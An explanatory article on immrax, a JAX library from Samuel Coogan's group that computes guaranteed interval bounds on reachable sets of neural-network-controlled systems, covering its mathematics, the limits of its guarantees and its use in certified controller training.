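# immrax: a JAX toolbox for interval reachability from Samuel Coogan's group

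## What is immrax, and what problem was it built to solve?

immrax is an open-source Python library that computes guaranteed bounds on the future of a dynamical system, meaning anything whose state changes over time according to a known equation: a pendulum, a drone, a car. The user supplies the equation and a range of possible starting states. The library returns, for each later moment, a range that certainly contains every state the system could then be in. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024), in *immrax*, introduced the library with one kind of system particularly in mind, the kind in which a neural network makes the control decisions.

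### A vehicle, an obstacle and a small box of starting states

The library's standard example is a vehicle on a flat plane. In the immrax documentation notebook *Efficient Reachability on a Neural Network Controlled Vehicle Using GPU Parallelization*, the vehicle's state consists of two position coordinates, a heading and a speed. A neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units takes this state as input and outputs an acceleration and an angle for the front wheels. Its developers trained it to copy a model predictive controller, a conventional controller that plans ahead by repeatedly solving an optimisation problem. That controller drives the vehicle to the origin while avoiding a round obstacle centred at (4, 4).

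In the notebook, the vehicle starts with a horizontal position between 7.95 and 8.05, a vertical position between 6.95 and 7.05, a heading within 0.01 radians of −120 degrees, and a speed between 1.99 and 2.01. The question is whether the network steers clear of the obstacle for the next 1.5 seconds from every one of those starting states.

A simulation runs the equations forward from one starting state to check whether the path crosses the circle. The notebook does this for 100 randomly chosen starting states. Even if all 100 paths are safe, an unsafe one could lie between them, because the box contains infinitely many states and a neural network's output can change sharply between nearby inputs. Running more simulations makes it less likely that an unsafe path has been missed, but can't rule one out.

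Reachability analysis follows whole sets of states instead of single paths. The *reachable set* at time t contains all states the system can be in at t, over every allowed starting state and every allowed disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a motor that delivers slightly more torque than the controller asked for. In symbols,

R(t) = { x(t) : x(0) ∈ X₀ and w(s) ∈ W for all s between 0 and t },

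where X₀ is the set of starting states, w is the disturbance and W is the range it can take. (The vehicle notebook sets the disturbance to zero.) With R(t) in hand for every moment up to 1.5 seconds, the safety question would reduce to geometry: does any of these sets touch the obstacle?

Computing R(t) exactly is impractical for most systems, which is the starting point of *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023). Tools therefore compute an *over-approximation*, a set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set but may be larger. If the over-approximation misses the obstacle, every real trajectory does too, but an overlap proves nothing because it may consist entirely of states the vehicle can never reach. A bound that covered the whole plane would be correct but useless, so a tool's quality depends heavily on how little its over-approximation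 adds to the reachable set.

immrax works with over-approximations of a very simple shape. An *interval*, or box, is a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate, so a box around the vehicle's four-number state takes eight numbers to write down. Boxes are cheap to store and cheap to push forward in time. They also fit badly, since a real reachable set is usually tilted or curved and the corners of the box around it then stick out into places the vehicle cannot go.

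### Why the network makes it harder

The vehicle's own equations are short. Writing φ for the heading, v for the speed, u₁ and u₂ for the two control actions, and ℓ for a fixed length of the vehicle, they are

dpₓ/dt = v cos(φ + β),  dp_y/dt = v sin(φ + β),  dφ/dt = (v/ℓ) sin β,  dv/dt = u₁,

with β = arctan(tan(u₂)/2), the angle at which the vehicle slips sideways relative to its heading. An engineer can read these lines and see roughly what a wider wheel angle will do. The *neural network controller*, a trained network that reads the state and outputs the control action, allows no such reading: this one holds about 10,800 trained numbers.

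The system and its controller together form the *closed loop*. If dx/dt = f(x, u, w) describes the vehicle and u = N(x) describes the network, the closed loop obeys dx/dt = f(x, N(x), w). Bounding everything the network might output, and then everything the vehicle might do under any of those outputs, gives a valid result that is often far too loose because it ignores which output belongs to which state. Suppose the vehicle drifts left and the network responds by steering right. The bound must also allow for a vehicle that drifts left while its network steers further left, so the box grows even though the real controller is pulling the trajectories together. Much of the group's work before immrax went into preserving the dependence of the network's output on the state.

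Speed also matters. In a plenary talk, *Formal Assurances for Autonomous Systems from Fast Reachability*, Coogan (2021) described uses that need the bound while the system is running. In one example, a quadrotor computed reachable sets in flight, on embedded hardware, as part of its own safety control. A method that takes an hour to compute a bound may be adequate for checking a finished design, but it is too slow for use in flight.

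### What JAX contributes

JAX is a framework for numerical computing in Python that researchers at Google DeepMind develop. Its central idea is the *function transform*, an operation that takes a function and returns a new one. immrax relies on three of them:

- `jit` compiles a function the first time someone calls it, which costs time once and makes later calls fast on a CPU, a GPU or one of Google's TPU chips.
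- `vmap` turns a function of one input into a function that processes many inputs in parallel.
- `grad` returns a function that computes the derivative of the original.

According to JAX's page on the Python Package Index (PyPI), *Transformable numerical computing at scale*, JAX was first described in 2018, when it offered only compilation and automatic differentiation. Users can now combine its transforms freely, for instance to compile and parallelize a derivative.

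The vehicle notebook shows why this is useful for bounding reachable sets. It splits the starting box into as many as 1,296 smaller boxes, with six slices along each of the four coordinates, because small boxes yield tighter bounds than one large box. Each small box can be handled independently, so the notebook defines a function that bounds the trajectories from a single box, applies `vmap` and then `jit`, and runs the computation for all the boxes on a GPU.

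The width of the final box depends on the controller's parameters. The derivative of the width with respect to those parameters gives the direction in which to change them so that the box shrinks. An engineer who can compute this derivative can use the bound to guide the controller's design, as well as to accept or reject a finished controller.

Harapanahalli and colleagues reported in 2024 that, to their knowledge, most tools for interval and reachability analysis, including their own earlier programs, lacked GPU parallelism, gradients or both. At least one reachability tool already used a GPU, and a library called jax_verify already computed interval bounds inside JAX. But jax_verify handled only the functions that occur in neural networks, and users had to convert its intervals by hand before and after compiling. The case for a new library was that it would combine support for arbitrary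 system equations, parallel hardware and derivatives.

### From mixed monotone systems to immrax

The mathematics behind immrax predates the software. A system is *mixed monotone* if its equations split into an increasing part and a decreasing part. For example, a − b increases in a and decreases in b. If a is between 1 and 2 and b is between 0 and 3, the smallest value, −2, comes from the smallest a and the largest b, and the largest value, 2, comes from the largest a and the smallest b. Two evaluations are therefore enough to bound the expression for all inputs in those ranges. Applying the same idea to a differential equation produces an *embedding system* with twice as many states as the original. A single trajectory of the embedding system encloses all the original trajectories.

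Coogan and Arcak published an influential use of this in 2015, in *Efficient finite abstraction of mixed monotone systems*. A finite abstraction replaces a continuous range of states with a finite number of cells and records which cells the system can move to from each one. Methods from computer science can then check or design a controller on the finite version. Building the record requires a reachable set for every cell, and there are many cells, so it helps that each bound takes only two evaluations.

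The method still required a decomposition function to express the split, and for a complicated system this function can take real effort to work out by hand. In *Interval reachability of nonlinear dynamical systems with neural network controllers*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) applied the method to systems controlled by neural networks. They took bounds on the network from an existing verification algorithm but still relied on a decomposition function for the rest of the system.

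Their next tool, npinterval, removed that step. It extends numpy, the array library underneath most scientific Python, with intervals as a new type of number. Each interval is a pair of ordinary floating-point numbers, and compiled C code carries out the operations on it. npinterval has a rule for each elementary operation. To add two intervals, it adds their lower bounds and adds their upper bounds. To multiply them, it computes the four products of their endpoints and keeps the smallest and the largest. Chaining such rules gives an *inclusion function*, which takes an input box and returns a box containing every possible output. In the numpy paper, Harapanahalli and colleagues showed that this is enough to build the embedding system, so a user who can write down the equations no longer needs to decompose them. Two Python packages for interval arithmetic already existed, but one had no native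 interval vectors or matrices and the other had no matrix operations, which made them awkward to use for studying neural networks.

ReachMM, the other tool from 2023, dealt with the closed loop. In *Efficient interaction-aware interval analysis of neural network feedback loops*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024) offered two ways to combine the network with the system. The simpler one inserts the network's bounds into the embedding system and takes the worst case for each coordinate separately. The more careful one uses bounds on the system's partial derivatives to track, to first order, how a change of state alters both the motion and the controller's response, so it keeps the link between drifting left and steering right. They reported better results than existing methods on several benchmarks and ran ReachMM on a platoon of vehicles with up to 200 states. That is a large number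 for this field, although a platoon consists of many similar vehicles and so may be easier for the method than 200 unrelated states.

Both tools ran only on the CPU and did not supply gradients. immrax rewrites their mathematics, including ReachMM's more careful treatment of the closed loop, as JAX transforms. A user passes in a function written in ordinary JAX and receives its inclusion function, which works with `jit`, `vmap` and `grad` like any other JAX function. Harapanahalli and colleagues posted the paper on 21 January 2024, revised it that April, and published it in the proceedings of a conference on hybrid systems the same year.

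### Who makes it

Akash Harapanahalli and Samuel Coogan wrote the 2024 paper in the School of Electrical and Computer Engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, where Coogan is an associate professor and runs the FACTS Lab. Saber Jafarpour had been a postdoctoral researcher there. He has been a research assistant professor at the University of Colorado Boulder since August 2023, according to the university's staff profile, *Saber Jafarpour*. The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the National Science Foundation helped fund immrax, and the Ford Motor Company had contributed to npinterval.

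In Georgia Tech's *An Interview with Sam Coogan*, from April 2020, Coogan said the wider aim was for large autonomous systems to "behave as the system designer intended". He was describing his group's research in general, much of it on transport, nearly four years before immrax existed, but the phrase still fairly describes the purpose of a reachability bound. The designer specifies a region the system should stay inside or an obstacle it should avoid, and the bound is used to prove that the model of the system does so.

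### The software at the end of 2026

The source code for immrax is in the FACTS Lab's public GitHub account, which for a long time was the only place to get it. In November 2025, the README still had instructions to clone the repository and install from the copy, and a note that a stable release would be on PyPI "soon", in wording unchanged since May 2024.

immrax has since been released on PyPI, where it had reached version 0.3.3 by May 2026 and 0.3.8 by 30 October 2026. Users can now install it with `pip install immrax` after installing a small geometry library called cdd on their machine. The package has optional extras for Nvidia GPUs, but the developers warn on its package page that they have not tested other accelerators. They call their test suite "useful (though not yet comprehensive)".

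In July 2026, the *Getting Started* instructions in immrax's documentation were still to clone the repository, at least two months after the package had reached PyPI. The vehicle notebook also showed an error that month at its third line, `import immrax`, because Python could not find the `_vendor` folder, which should have held a bundled copy of jax_verify. The cells after the error showed code but no results.

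The error is probably less serious than it looks. The file path in the message belongs to a developer's working copy, so the page shows the saved output of one failed run on one machine, and a user who installs from PyPI won't necessarily get the same error. The installable package also shrank from 384 kilobytes in version 0.3.3 to 68 in version 0.3.8, which may mean that the developers have removed the bundled copy. Newcomers would do better to start with the PyPI instructions than with the documentation site, and to check their installation with `compare.py`, the short script the developers recommend for this.

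immrax will remain a burden to maintain because it builds its inclusion functions from JAX's internal representation of the user's code, and JAX keeps changing (it had reached version 0.12.1 by August 2026). Researchers are still building on the library, though. *Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots* (April 2026) applies it to a simplified two-legged walker, whose smooth motion is interrupted each time a foot strikes the ground. The paper uses a newer part of immrax that handles sets shaped by a norm, such as ellipsoids, instead of boxes, and it differentiates the whole computation with respect to the walker's parameters.

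## How does immrax compute a reachable set, and what does the result guarantee?

immrax works in two stages. It first converts the system's equation into a function that bounds the rate of change over a whole box of states. It then uses those rates to move the walls of the box forward in time. In theory the moving box contains every reachable state. The code follows the walls only approximately, however, which weakens what a user can claim from the result.

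### Bounding a function over a box

Let a be the vector of a box's lower bounds and b the vector of its upper bounds. An inclusion function for f consists of two functions, L and U, such that

L(a, b) ≤ f(x) ≤ U(a, b) for every x between a and b,

with the inequalities holding in each coordinate. The best possible L and U are the exact minimum and maximum of f over the box. Finding them means solving an optimisation problem for each new box, which is rarely practical, so immrax provides three cheaper constructions.

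The simplest inclusion function is the *natural inclusion function*, which `natif` builds by chaining rules for single operations, as npinterval did. If f = f₁ ∘ f₂ ∘ … ∘ fₖ and each fᵢ has an inclusion function Fᵢ, then F₁ ∘ F₂ ∘ … ∘ Fₖ is an inclusion function for f. JAX runs the user's code once with placeholders instead of numbers and records each basic operation, or primitive, in an internal program called the ClosedJaxpr. Harapanahalli and colleagues explain that immrax then runs this program on intervals instead of arrays, replacing each primitive with an interval version. For the supported primitives, which include addition, multiplication, sine and square root, this version gives the tightest possible bounds.

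`natif` can't handle code that uses an unsupported primitive, but the supported primitives are enough for fairly detailed models. For example, *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) uses immrax to bound a six-dimensional vehicle model that includes the engine and tyre slip.

Harapanahalli and colleagues illustrate the three constructions on the function

f(x₁, x₂) = ((x₁ + x₂)², x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂),

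with both inputs between −0.1 and 0.1. The second output takes four operations:

| Operation | Interval |
|---|---|
| s = x₁ + x₂ | [−0.2, 0.2] |
| p = 2 · x₁ | [−0.2, 0.2] |
| q = p · x₂ | [−0.02, 0.02] |
| s + q | [−0.22, 0.22] |

The true range of this output is [−0.18, 0.22]. The natural lower bound is −0.22 because interval arithmetic bounds the sum and the product term separately, then adds their minimums, −0.2 and −0.02. No pair of inputs produces both minimums, because the sum is −0.2 only when both inputs are −0.1, and the product term is then +0.02.

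The bound on the first output, [0, 0.04], is exact only because the formula is written as a square. If the user expands it into x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², the natural bound becomes [−0.02, 0.04], which includes negative values that a square can't take. Jafarpour and colleagues plot the same effect for a similar function.

### Using derivatives to keep the terms together

The second construction bounds how fast f can change. Let J(a, b) be a matrix of intervals that contains the Jacobian of f, its matrix of partial derivatives, at every point of the box. For any point c in the box, usually the centre,

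F(a, b) = f(c) + J(a, b) · ([a, b] − c)

is an inclusion function. This is the *Jacobian-based* form, which `jacif` builds. JAX's automatic differentiation supplies the Jacobian as ordinary JAX code, which `natif` can then bound.

In the example, c = 0 and f(c) = 0. Both derivatives of the first output are 2(x₁ + x₂), which lies between −0.4 and 0.4. Each input is at most 0.1 in size, so each coordinate contributes ±0.04, and the bound is ±0.08. The derivatives of the second output are 1 + 2x₂ and 1 + 2x₁, both between 0.8 and 1.2, so each coordinate contributes ±0.12, and the bound is ±0.24. Both bounds are looser than the natural ones.

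The *mixed Jacobian-based* form, from `mjacif`, recovers some of this loss by moving from the centre to x one coordinate at a time. While x₁ changes, x₂ is still at its central value, so the derivative with respect to x₁ needs a bound only along that line. In general,

F(a, b) = f(c) + M(a, b) · ([a, b] − c),

where column i of M bounds the derivative with respect to xᵢ while the first i coordinates range over the box and the rest stay at c. In the first column of the example, 2(x₁ + x₂) shrinks to ±0.2 and 1 + 2x₂ becomes exactly 1. The second column stays as it was. The first output is then within ±0.02 ± 0.04 = ±0.06, and the second within ±0.1 ± 0.12 = ±0.22.

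| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [0, 0.04] | [−0.18, 0.22] |
| Natural | [0, 0.04] | [−0.22, 0.22] |
| Jacobian-based | [−0.08, 0.08] | [−0.24, 0.24] |
| Mixed Jacobian-based | [−0.06, 0.06] | [−0.22, 0.22] |

Harapanahalli and colleagues print ±0.24 for the last entry, whereas Jafarpour and colleagues give ±0.22 for the same function and method. The discrepancy probably comes from a coding error. The listing in the immrax paper multiplies `x[1]` by `x[2]`, but Python counts from zero, so a vector of two numbers has only `x[0]` and `x[1]`. According to *The Sharp Bits*, JAX's guide to its own pitfalls, reading past the end of an array returns the last entry without raising an error. The program would then have bounded x₁ + x₂ + 2x₂², for which the three forms give ±0.22, ±0.24 and ±0.24, exactly the printed figures. If this inference from the listing is right,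 immrax correctly bounded a function that its developers had not meant to write. Other users can make the same mistake, since the bound always applies to the equations as coded.

The natural form does best in this example, but the derivative-based forms have an advantage on small boxes. As a box shrinks, the excess in a natural bound generally falls in proportion to the box's width, while the excess in a Jacobian-based bound falls with the square of the width. In the extreme case of x − x, the natural bound on [0, 1] is [−1, 1], but the derivative is 1 − 1 = 0, so the Jacobian-based bound is zero.

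Users can combine several forms, because if two boxes both contain the true range, so does their overlap. For example, immrax can compute the mixed form around several points and in several coordinate orders, then keep only the overlap. Jafarpour and colleagues expand around corners of the box and obtain exactly [−0.18, 0.22] for the second output. This output increases in both inputs, so its minimum is at the lower corner and its maximum is at the upper one. immrax's vehicle notebook expands around just these two corners, in a single order. The vehicle example has eight variables (time, four states, two controls and a disturbance), which would allow 256 corners and 40,320 orders.

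### Moving the walls of the box

For a dynamical system dx/dt = f(x, w), the function to bound is the rate of change itself. The embedding system gives each wall of the box its own equation:

daᵢ/dt = Lᵢ(a, b[i:a], W),  dbᵢ/dt = Uᵢ(a[i:b], b, W).

Here W is the range of the disturbance, b[i:a] is the vector b with aᵢ in place of bᵢ, and a[i:b] is the vector a with bᵢ in place of aᵢ. Each substitution restricts the box to one of its faces, so the face at bᵢ moves at the highest speed that f gives in direction i for states on that face. A face is a box with zero width in one direction, so the same inclusion function works on it.

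Only the states on a face of the box matter, because a continuous trajectory must reach a face before it can leave, and its outward speed there is at most the speed of the face. For example, if dx/dt = −x on [−1, 1], every trajectory converges to zero. Bounding the rate over the whole box gives a range of −1 to 1, so the upper face would initially move outwards at speed 1 and the box would grow as eᵗ. On the face x = 1 the rate is −1, so the face moves inwards and the box shrinks as e⁻ᵗ, as the true set does.

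Jafarpour and colleagues prove a general theorem: if the embedding system starts from the lower and upper bounds of the initial box, then at every later time the box [a(t), b(t)] contains the state of every trajectory that started inside, for any disturbance within its range. They use a comparison lemma from monotone systems theory, and also show that the minimal inclusion function gives the tightest boxes that any embedding system of this kind can produce.

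### The wrapping effect

Even the tightest boxes can be very loose. Consider a point circling the origin:

dx₁/dt = x₂,  dx₂/dt = −x₁.

Each equation is so simple that its inclusion function is exact. The embedding system is

da₁/dt = a₂,  db₁/dt = b₂,  da₂/dt = −b₁,  db₂/dt = −a₁.

Subtracting the lower walls from the upper ones gives the widths of the box, d₁ = b₁ − a₁ and d₂ = b₂ − a₂, which obey

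dd₁/dt = d₂,  dd₂/dt = d₁.

If the box starts as a square, both widths grow as eᵗ. After a full turn, at t = 2π, each side of the box is e^(2π) ≈ 535 times its original length. The true set has only rotated and is back where it began. Even when that set is tilted 45°, the smallest upright box around it is only 1.41 times as wide as the original.

This is the *wrapping effect*. The rotated square doesn't fit an upright box exactly, so the embedding system encloses it in a slightly larger one. At every moment, it also treats the added corners as reachable states and encloses them too. A better inclusion function can't help because this one is already exact.

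Partitioning helps because each small box starts with less width to magnify. With six slices along each axis, the union of the final boxes in this example is about 90 times as wide as the original square, instead of 535 times. A shorter time horizon helps even more. After 1.5 time units, a single box is only 4.5 times as wide as it was at the start.

The other remedy is to change the shape of the set. Jafarpour and colleagues add redundant coordinates such as x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, whose bounds cut off the corners of the original box. *Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling* (2025) reduces the manual tuning this requires and uses immrax to apply one procedure to an oscillator, a chemical reaction and a group of vehicles. *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming* (2025) replaces the box with a set defined by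 a norm and uses optimal control to choose how the set's shape changes along the trajectory. For the circling point, a disc would work without changing shape, because rotation leaves a disc unchanged.

### Adding the neural network

A neural network controller is a composition of simple operations too, so `natif` could in principle bound the whole closed loop. Through layers of a hundred units the lost dependencies would pile up quickly. immrax uses CROWN instead, a method that bounds a network's output above and below by linear functions of its input. For a network N and a given box, CROWN returns matrices and vectors such that

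C₁x + d₁ ≤ N(x) ≤ C₂x + d₂ for every x in the box.

Unlike a plain interval for the output, these bounds still depend on x. For example, in the system dx/dt = x + u with the controller u = −2x, u lies between −2 and 2 over the box [−1, 1]. A plain interval allows any of these values at x = 1, so dx/dt could be as high as 3 there and the box would grow. Keeping the dependence on x lets the terms combine to give dx/dt = x − 2x = −x, which is −1 at x = 1, so the box shrinks.

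In one dimension, bounding u on each face separately would also give −1, because the face is a single point. The methods come apart in two dimensions, as an example from Jafarpour and colleagues shows:

dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + x₂,  dx₂/dt = x₁ − 2x₂ + u,  u = −3x₁ − 3x₂.

Suppose x₁ lies between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 1, and consider the upper face, x₂ = 1. Over the whole box, u can be as large as 9, and using that full range gives an upper bound of 9 on dx₂/dt. Using only the values u takes on the face lowers the bound to 3. Substituting the controller's formula for u first gives dx₂/dt = −2x₁ − 5x₂, which is at most −1 on the face. Only this last bound is negative, so only it proves that trajectories cannot leave through the face. Checking the other three faces in the same way shows that the box is a *forward invariant set*, meaning that trajectories starting inside it never leave.

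A nonlinear system has no fixed coefficients to combine, so immrax uses bounds on the partial derivatives in their place. Leaving out the disturbance, let u₀ be the smallest control action that CROWN allows, and let Mₓ and Mᵤ be lower bounds on the derivatives of f with respect to the state and the control. Expanding around the lower corner gives

f(x, N(x)) ≥ f(a, u₀) + Mₓ(x − a) + Mᵤ(N(x) − u₀).

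This is valid because neither x − a nor N(x) − u₀ is ever negative, which is why the expansion starts from a corner instead of the centre. immrax then replaces N(x) with CROWN's lower line where an entry of Mᵤ is positive and with the upper line where it is negative. Collecting everything that multiplies x yields the matrix

H = Mₓ + Mᵤ⁺C₁ + Mᵤ⁻C₂,

where Mᵤ⁺ and Mᵤ⁻ hold the positive and negative entries of Mᵤ. In the one-dimensional example, H = 1 + 1 · (−2) = −1. Only after forming H does immrax insert the ends of the box, so the controller's correction has already offset the system's drift. The upper bound works the same way.

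In its vehicle notebook, immrax computes the CROWN bounds and the derivative bounds separately for each face. A four-dimensional box has eight faces, so each evaluation of the embedding system requires eight analyses of the network. Jafarpour and colleagues prove that for linear systems the combined bound is never looser than the face-by-face one. For nonlinear systems, either bound can be the looser one because a large box loosens the derivative bounds, so computing both and keeping the overlap can give a tighter bound.

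### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem applies to the exact trajectory of the embedding system, but immrax approximates that trajectory with a numerical solver, diffrax, using one of two methods that don't bound their own error. The methods are Euler's, which follows the current slope in a straight line for a fixed time, and Tsit5, which is more accurate and evaluates the slope several times per step.

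This can make a computed box too small. For dx/dt = x with an upper wall at 1, the wall should reach e^1.5 ≈ 4.48 after 1.5 time units. Twelve Euler steps of 0.125, the step size in immrax's vehicle notebook, put it at 1.125¹² ≈ 4.11, so the trajectory that starts at 1 ends outside the box. Tsit5 with the same steps would be off by less than one part in a million. In many systems the looseness from wrapping is far larger than the integration error and hides it, but the code doesn't check this. The 100 simulated paths in the notebook wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they are computed with the same solver and step size.

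The theorem also applies at every moment, but the notebook draws boxes only at the solver's steps. The vehicle starts at a speed of about 2, so it moves about 0.25 units per step. Its first box is only 0.1 units wide, so successive boxes can leave gaps where a path could hit the edge of the obstacle. To rule this out, a user has to bound the motion between steps separately.

Rounding is a smaller problem. Interval libraries traditionally round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that rounding errors can only enlarge a box. Harapanahalli and colleagues state in a footnote that immrax does not bound rounding errors. JAX uses single precision by default, which keeps about seven significant digits. Switching to double precision makes the errors much smaller but doesn't bound them.

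Neither limit appears to have changed since 2024. immrax's reference pages list no option for outward rounding, and the PyPI description of version 0.3.8 mentions neither rounding control nor a solver with guaranteed error bounds. *Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots* still uses diffrax to find the point where the walker's foot meets the ground.

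Some other tools do enclose the integration error. Flow\*, JuliaReach and Ariadne use *Taylor models*, which combine a polynomial approximation of the solution with an interval that bounds the remainder. In *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, Qian and Platzer (2026) work through dx/dt = x² for starting values z between 1 and 1.25 and a time step of 1/8. Their candidate solution is z + z²t ± 0.125. Substituting any function within that margin into the right-hand side of the equation and integrating gives a result that differs from z + z²t by between −0.047 and 0.082. Since these differences are within the margin, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solution also stays within it throughout the step.

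But more rigorous mathematics doesn't rule out faulty code. Qian and Platzer found bugs in two Taylor-model implementations that made their supposedly guaranteed enclosures wrong, and they built a separate program to check such results. It accepts only polynomial equations, so it can't handle the sines and cosines in the vehicle model. An immrax user can at least halve the time step, switch to double precision and see how far the sides of the box move. This gives an estimate of the numerical error, and the distance between the box and the obstacle should be many times larger than that estimate before anyone relies on the result.

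## Can a controller be trained with its safety certificate in the loop?

It can, at least in simulation and for systems with up to 56 states. Because immrax's bounds are differentiable, a bound can be a term in the *loss*, the number that training minimizes. Each training step then moves the controller towards one that passes verification, whereas the usual procedure is to train a controller first and verify it afterwards.

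Training against the bound also reduces the looseness of the over-approximation, so it favours controllers whose safety is easy to prove.

### Swinging up a pendulum

Harapanahalli and colleagues tried this in 2024 on a pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg on a half-metre rod. A motor has to swing it from hanging straight down to upright, and the torque it delivers may differ from the requested torque by up to 2%. The controller is not a neural network but a plan with a correction:

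u(t) = u_ff(t) + K(x(t) − x_nom(t)).

Here u_ff is a planned torque for each time step, and x_nom is the path the pendulum would follow under that plan without disturbance. K holds two numbers that set how strongly the motor responds to errors in angle and speed.

The optimiser looks for small torques, a small K and narrow boxes. It constrains the walls of the box so that, from a chosen time onwards, every state inside has an angle within 5 degrees of upright and a speed of at most 0.1 radians per second. A plan that meets these constraints should work for every disturbance in the allowed range.

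JAX supplied the first and second derivatives to IPOPT, a general-purpose optimisation program. Setup and compilation took 147.91 seconds, 98% of the total, and the 100 solver iterations took 2.60 seconds. That wait is worthwhile mainly for someone who will solve many similar problems.

The result is slightly weaker than a proof because IPOPT met the constraints only to within 0.00014 and the box was computed with Euler steps, which introduce integration error. A slightly smaller target would compensate for the constraint violation.

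The derivation also has a gap. It bounds the derivatives with the torque fixed at its planned value, then applies those bounds to the torque after feedback. This can omit the product of the disturbance and the feedback correction, which is at most 2% of the correction. Varying the disturbance before the torque in the mixed Jacobian-based form would cover this product, but the printed code lists the torque first and specifies no other order. The effect is probably small here, but a certificate has to include it.

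### From boxes to polytopes

The pendulum's certificate covers a fixed period, and the optimiser must integrate the embedding system at every iteration. A forward invariant set gives a guarantee for all time and takes less computation to check, because a single evaluation of the embedding system can show that no face of the box is moving outwards.

Unfortunately, many systems have no invariant box. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, illustrate this with an object that a controller pushes along a line:

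dx₁/dt = x₂,  dx₂/dt = u,

where x₁ is the position, x₂ the velocity and u the force. Take the box with both coordinates between −1 and 1. At the corner (1, 1) the object is at the right-hand edge and moving right. The force can change its velocity but not its position at that instant, so the object leaves whatever the controller does. Every box around the origin has such a corner.

Adding the constraint that x₁ + x₂ lies between −1 and 1 cuts off the two bad corners and leaves a hexagon. With the controller u = −2x₁ − 3x₂, three of its faces can be checked by hand:

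| Face | States on it | Outward speed | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | x₂ from −1 to 0 | x₂ | 0 |
| x₂ = 1 | x₁ from −1 to 0 | −2x₁ − 3 | −1 |
| x₁ + x₂ = 1 | x₁ from 0 to 1 | −2(x₁ + x₂) | −2 |

The other three faces are mirror images. No outward speed is positive, so the hexagon is forward invariant.

The embedding system handles only boxes, so Harapanahalli and Coogan *lift* the original system into a space with more coordinates. Here the coordinates are y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ and y₃ = x₁ + x₂. The hexagon becomes the slice of a cube that lies on the plane y₃ = y₁ + y₂, and real trajectories never leave this plane. In general, y = Hx for a matrix H with one row per pair of opposite faces, and any bounded convex polytope can be written this way.

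A plain interval calculation doesn't account for the plane. On the face y₁ = 1, for example, it allows y₂ and y₃ to both equal 1, even though y₃ must equal 1 + y₂. *Interval refinement* uses this equation to shrink the face before bounding the motion on it. Since y₃ is at most 1, y₂ is at most 0, and since y₂ is at least −1, y₃ is at least 0.

The lifted equations also need a formula for recovering x from y. Many formulas work because y contains redundant information. The standard choice, the pseudoinverse of H, gives x₂ = (−y₁ + 2y₂ + y₃)/3. On the face y₁ = 1, the outward speed is x₂. Without refinement, its upper bound is 2/3, which does not rule out outward motion. Refinement lowers the bound to its exact value, 0.

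On the face y₃ = 1, the same formula gives −4/3 instead of the true −2, because the bound allows y₁ and y₂ to both be zero when they must add up to 1. Using x₁ = y₃ − y₂ and x₂ = y₂ would give the exact value on every face. Because these formulas agree on the plane but give different bounds, Harapanahalli and Coogan let training adjust the formula along with the network, and found this crucial in practice.

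### Turning the sign check into a loss

Let Lᵢ and Uᵢ be the rates at which the embedding system moves the lower and upper walls of the lifted box. The certificate requires every Lᵢ to be at least zero and every Uᵢ to be at most zero. The corresponding loss is

Σ max(0, Uᵢ + ε) + Σ max(0, ε − Lᵢ),

where ε is a small positive margin. A face that satisfies its condition with this margin contributes nothing, so training can concentrate on the faces that fail and on whatever else the controller should do. The function max(0, z) is known as ReLU. Training stops once all the signs are right, which can happen before every face has reached the full margin.

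Harapanahalli and Coogan tested the method on a segway model with three states: tilt, speed and tilt rate. Eleven physical parameters could each vary by ±2%. The polytope was a slanted box, with faces aligned to the directions in which the system linearised around upright decays independently. The network had two hidden layers of 32 units and learned to copy a standard linear controller at 1,000 random states per training step. To tighten the bounds, the program split each parameter's range in half, computed bounds for all 2,048 combinations on the GPU and kept the worst one for each face. Training produced a certificate after 595 steps.

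They compared this with *FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022), which learns the controller together with a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that should decrease along every trajectory. The certified set contains all states below a chosen energy level, which makes it an ellipsoid. During training, FI-ODE checks the decrease only at sampled states. Afterwards, it covers the ellipsoid's surface with grid points and uses CROWN to verify a small neighbourhood of each one.

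| | Polytope training | FI-ODE |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 139 s | not reported |
| Training | 11.4 s, including verification | 139 s |
| Separate verification | none | 2,619 s |
| Total | 150.4 s | 2,758 s |
| Volume of the certified set | 0.00152 | 0.158 |

The polytope method was about 18 times faster than FI-ODE overall, but nearly all of the time saved was in verification. FI-ODE's training alone took slightly less time than the entire polytope method. FI-ODE also certified a set 104 times larger by volume, or about 4.7 times wider in each direction on average. The times aren't directly comparable, because a smaller region around the balance point is probably easier to certify. Part of the difference in volume arises because FI-ODE can reshape its ellipsoid during training, whereas Harapanahalli and Coogan fixed their polytope in advance.

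The segway example also shows why simulated tests are a poor substitute for a certificate. Huang and colleagues trained one version of the controller with deliberately unfavourable parameters but didn't concentrate its training samples near the boundary of the set. Under the worst parameters they could find, it kept 97.8% of 1,000 hard test trajectories inside the set, yet it failed to obtain the robust certificate. Only the version trained with both unfavourable parameters and samples concentrated near the boundary obtained one.

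### How far it scales

Harapanahalli and Coogan ran a larger test on a platoon of vehicles, each with a position and a velocity. A disturbance could change each vehicle's acceleration by up to 10%. All the vehicles shared one small network. Every third vehicle was a leader, which measured its own position and its distance to the neighbouring leaders, while the others had data only on their nearest neighbours. As in the example of the object on a line, no box can be invariant, so the method added one coordinate per vehicle.

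| Vehicles | States | Lifted states | Compilation | Training | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 35.8 s | 6.90 s | 724 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 64.4 s | 57.7 s | 725 |
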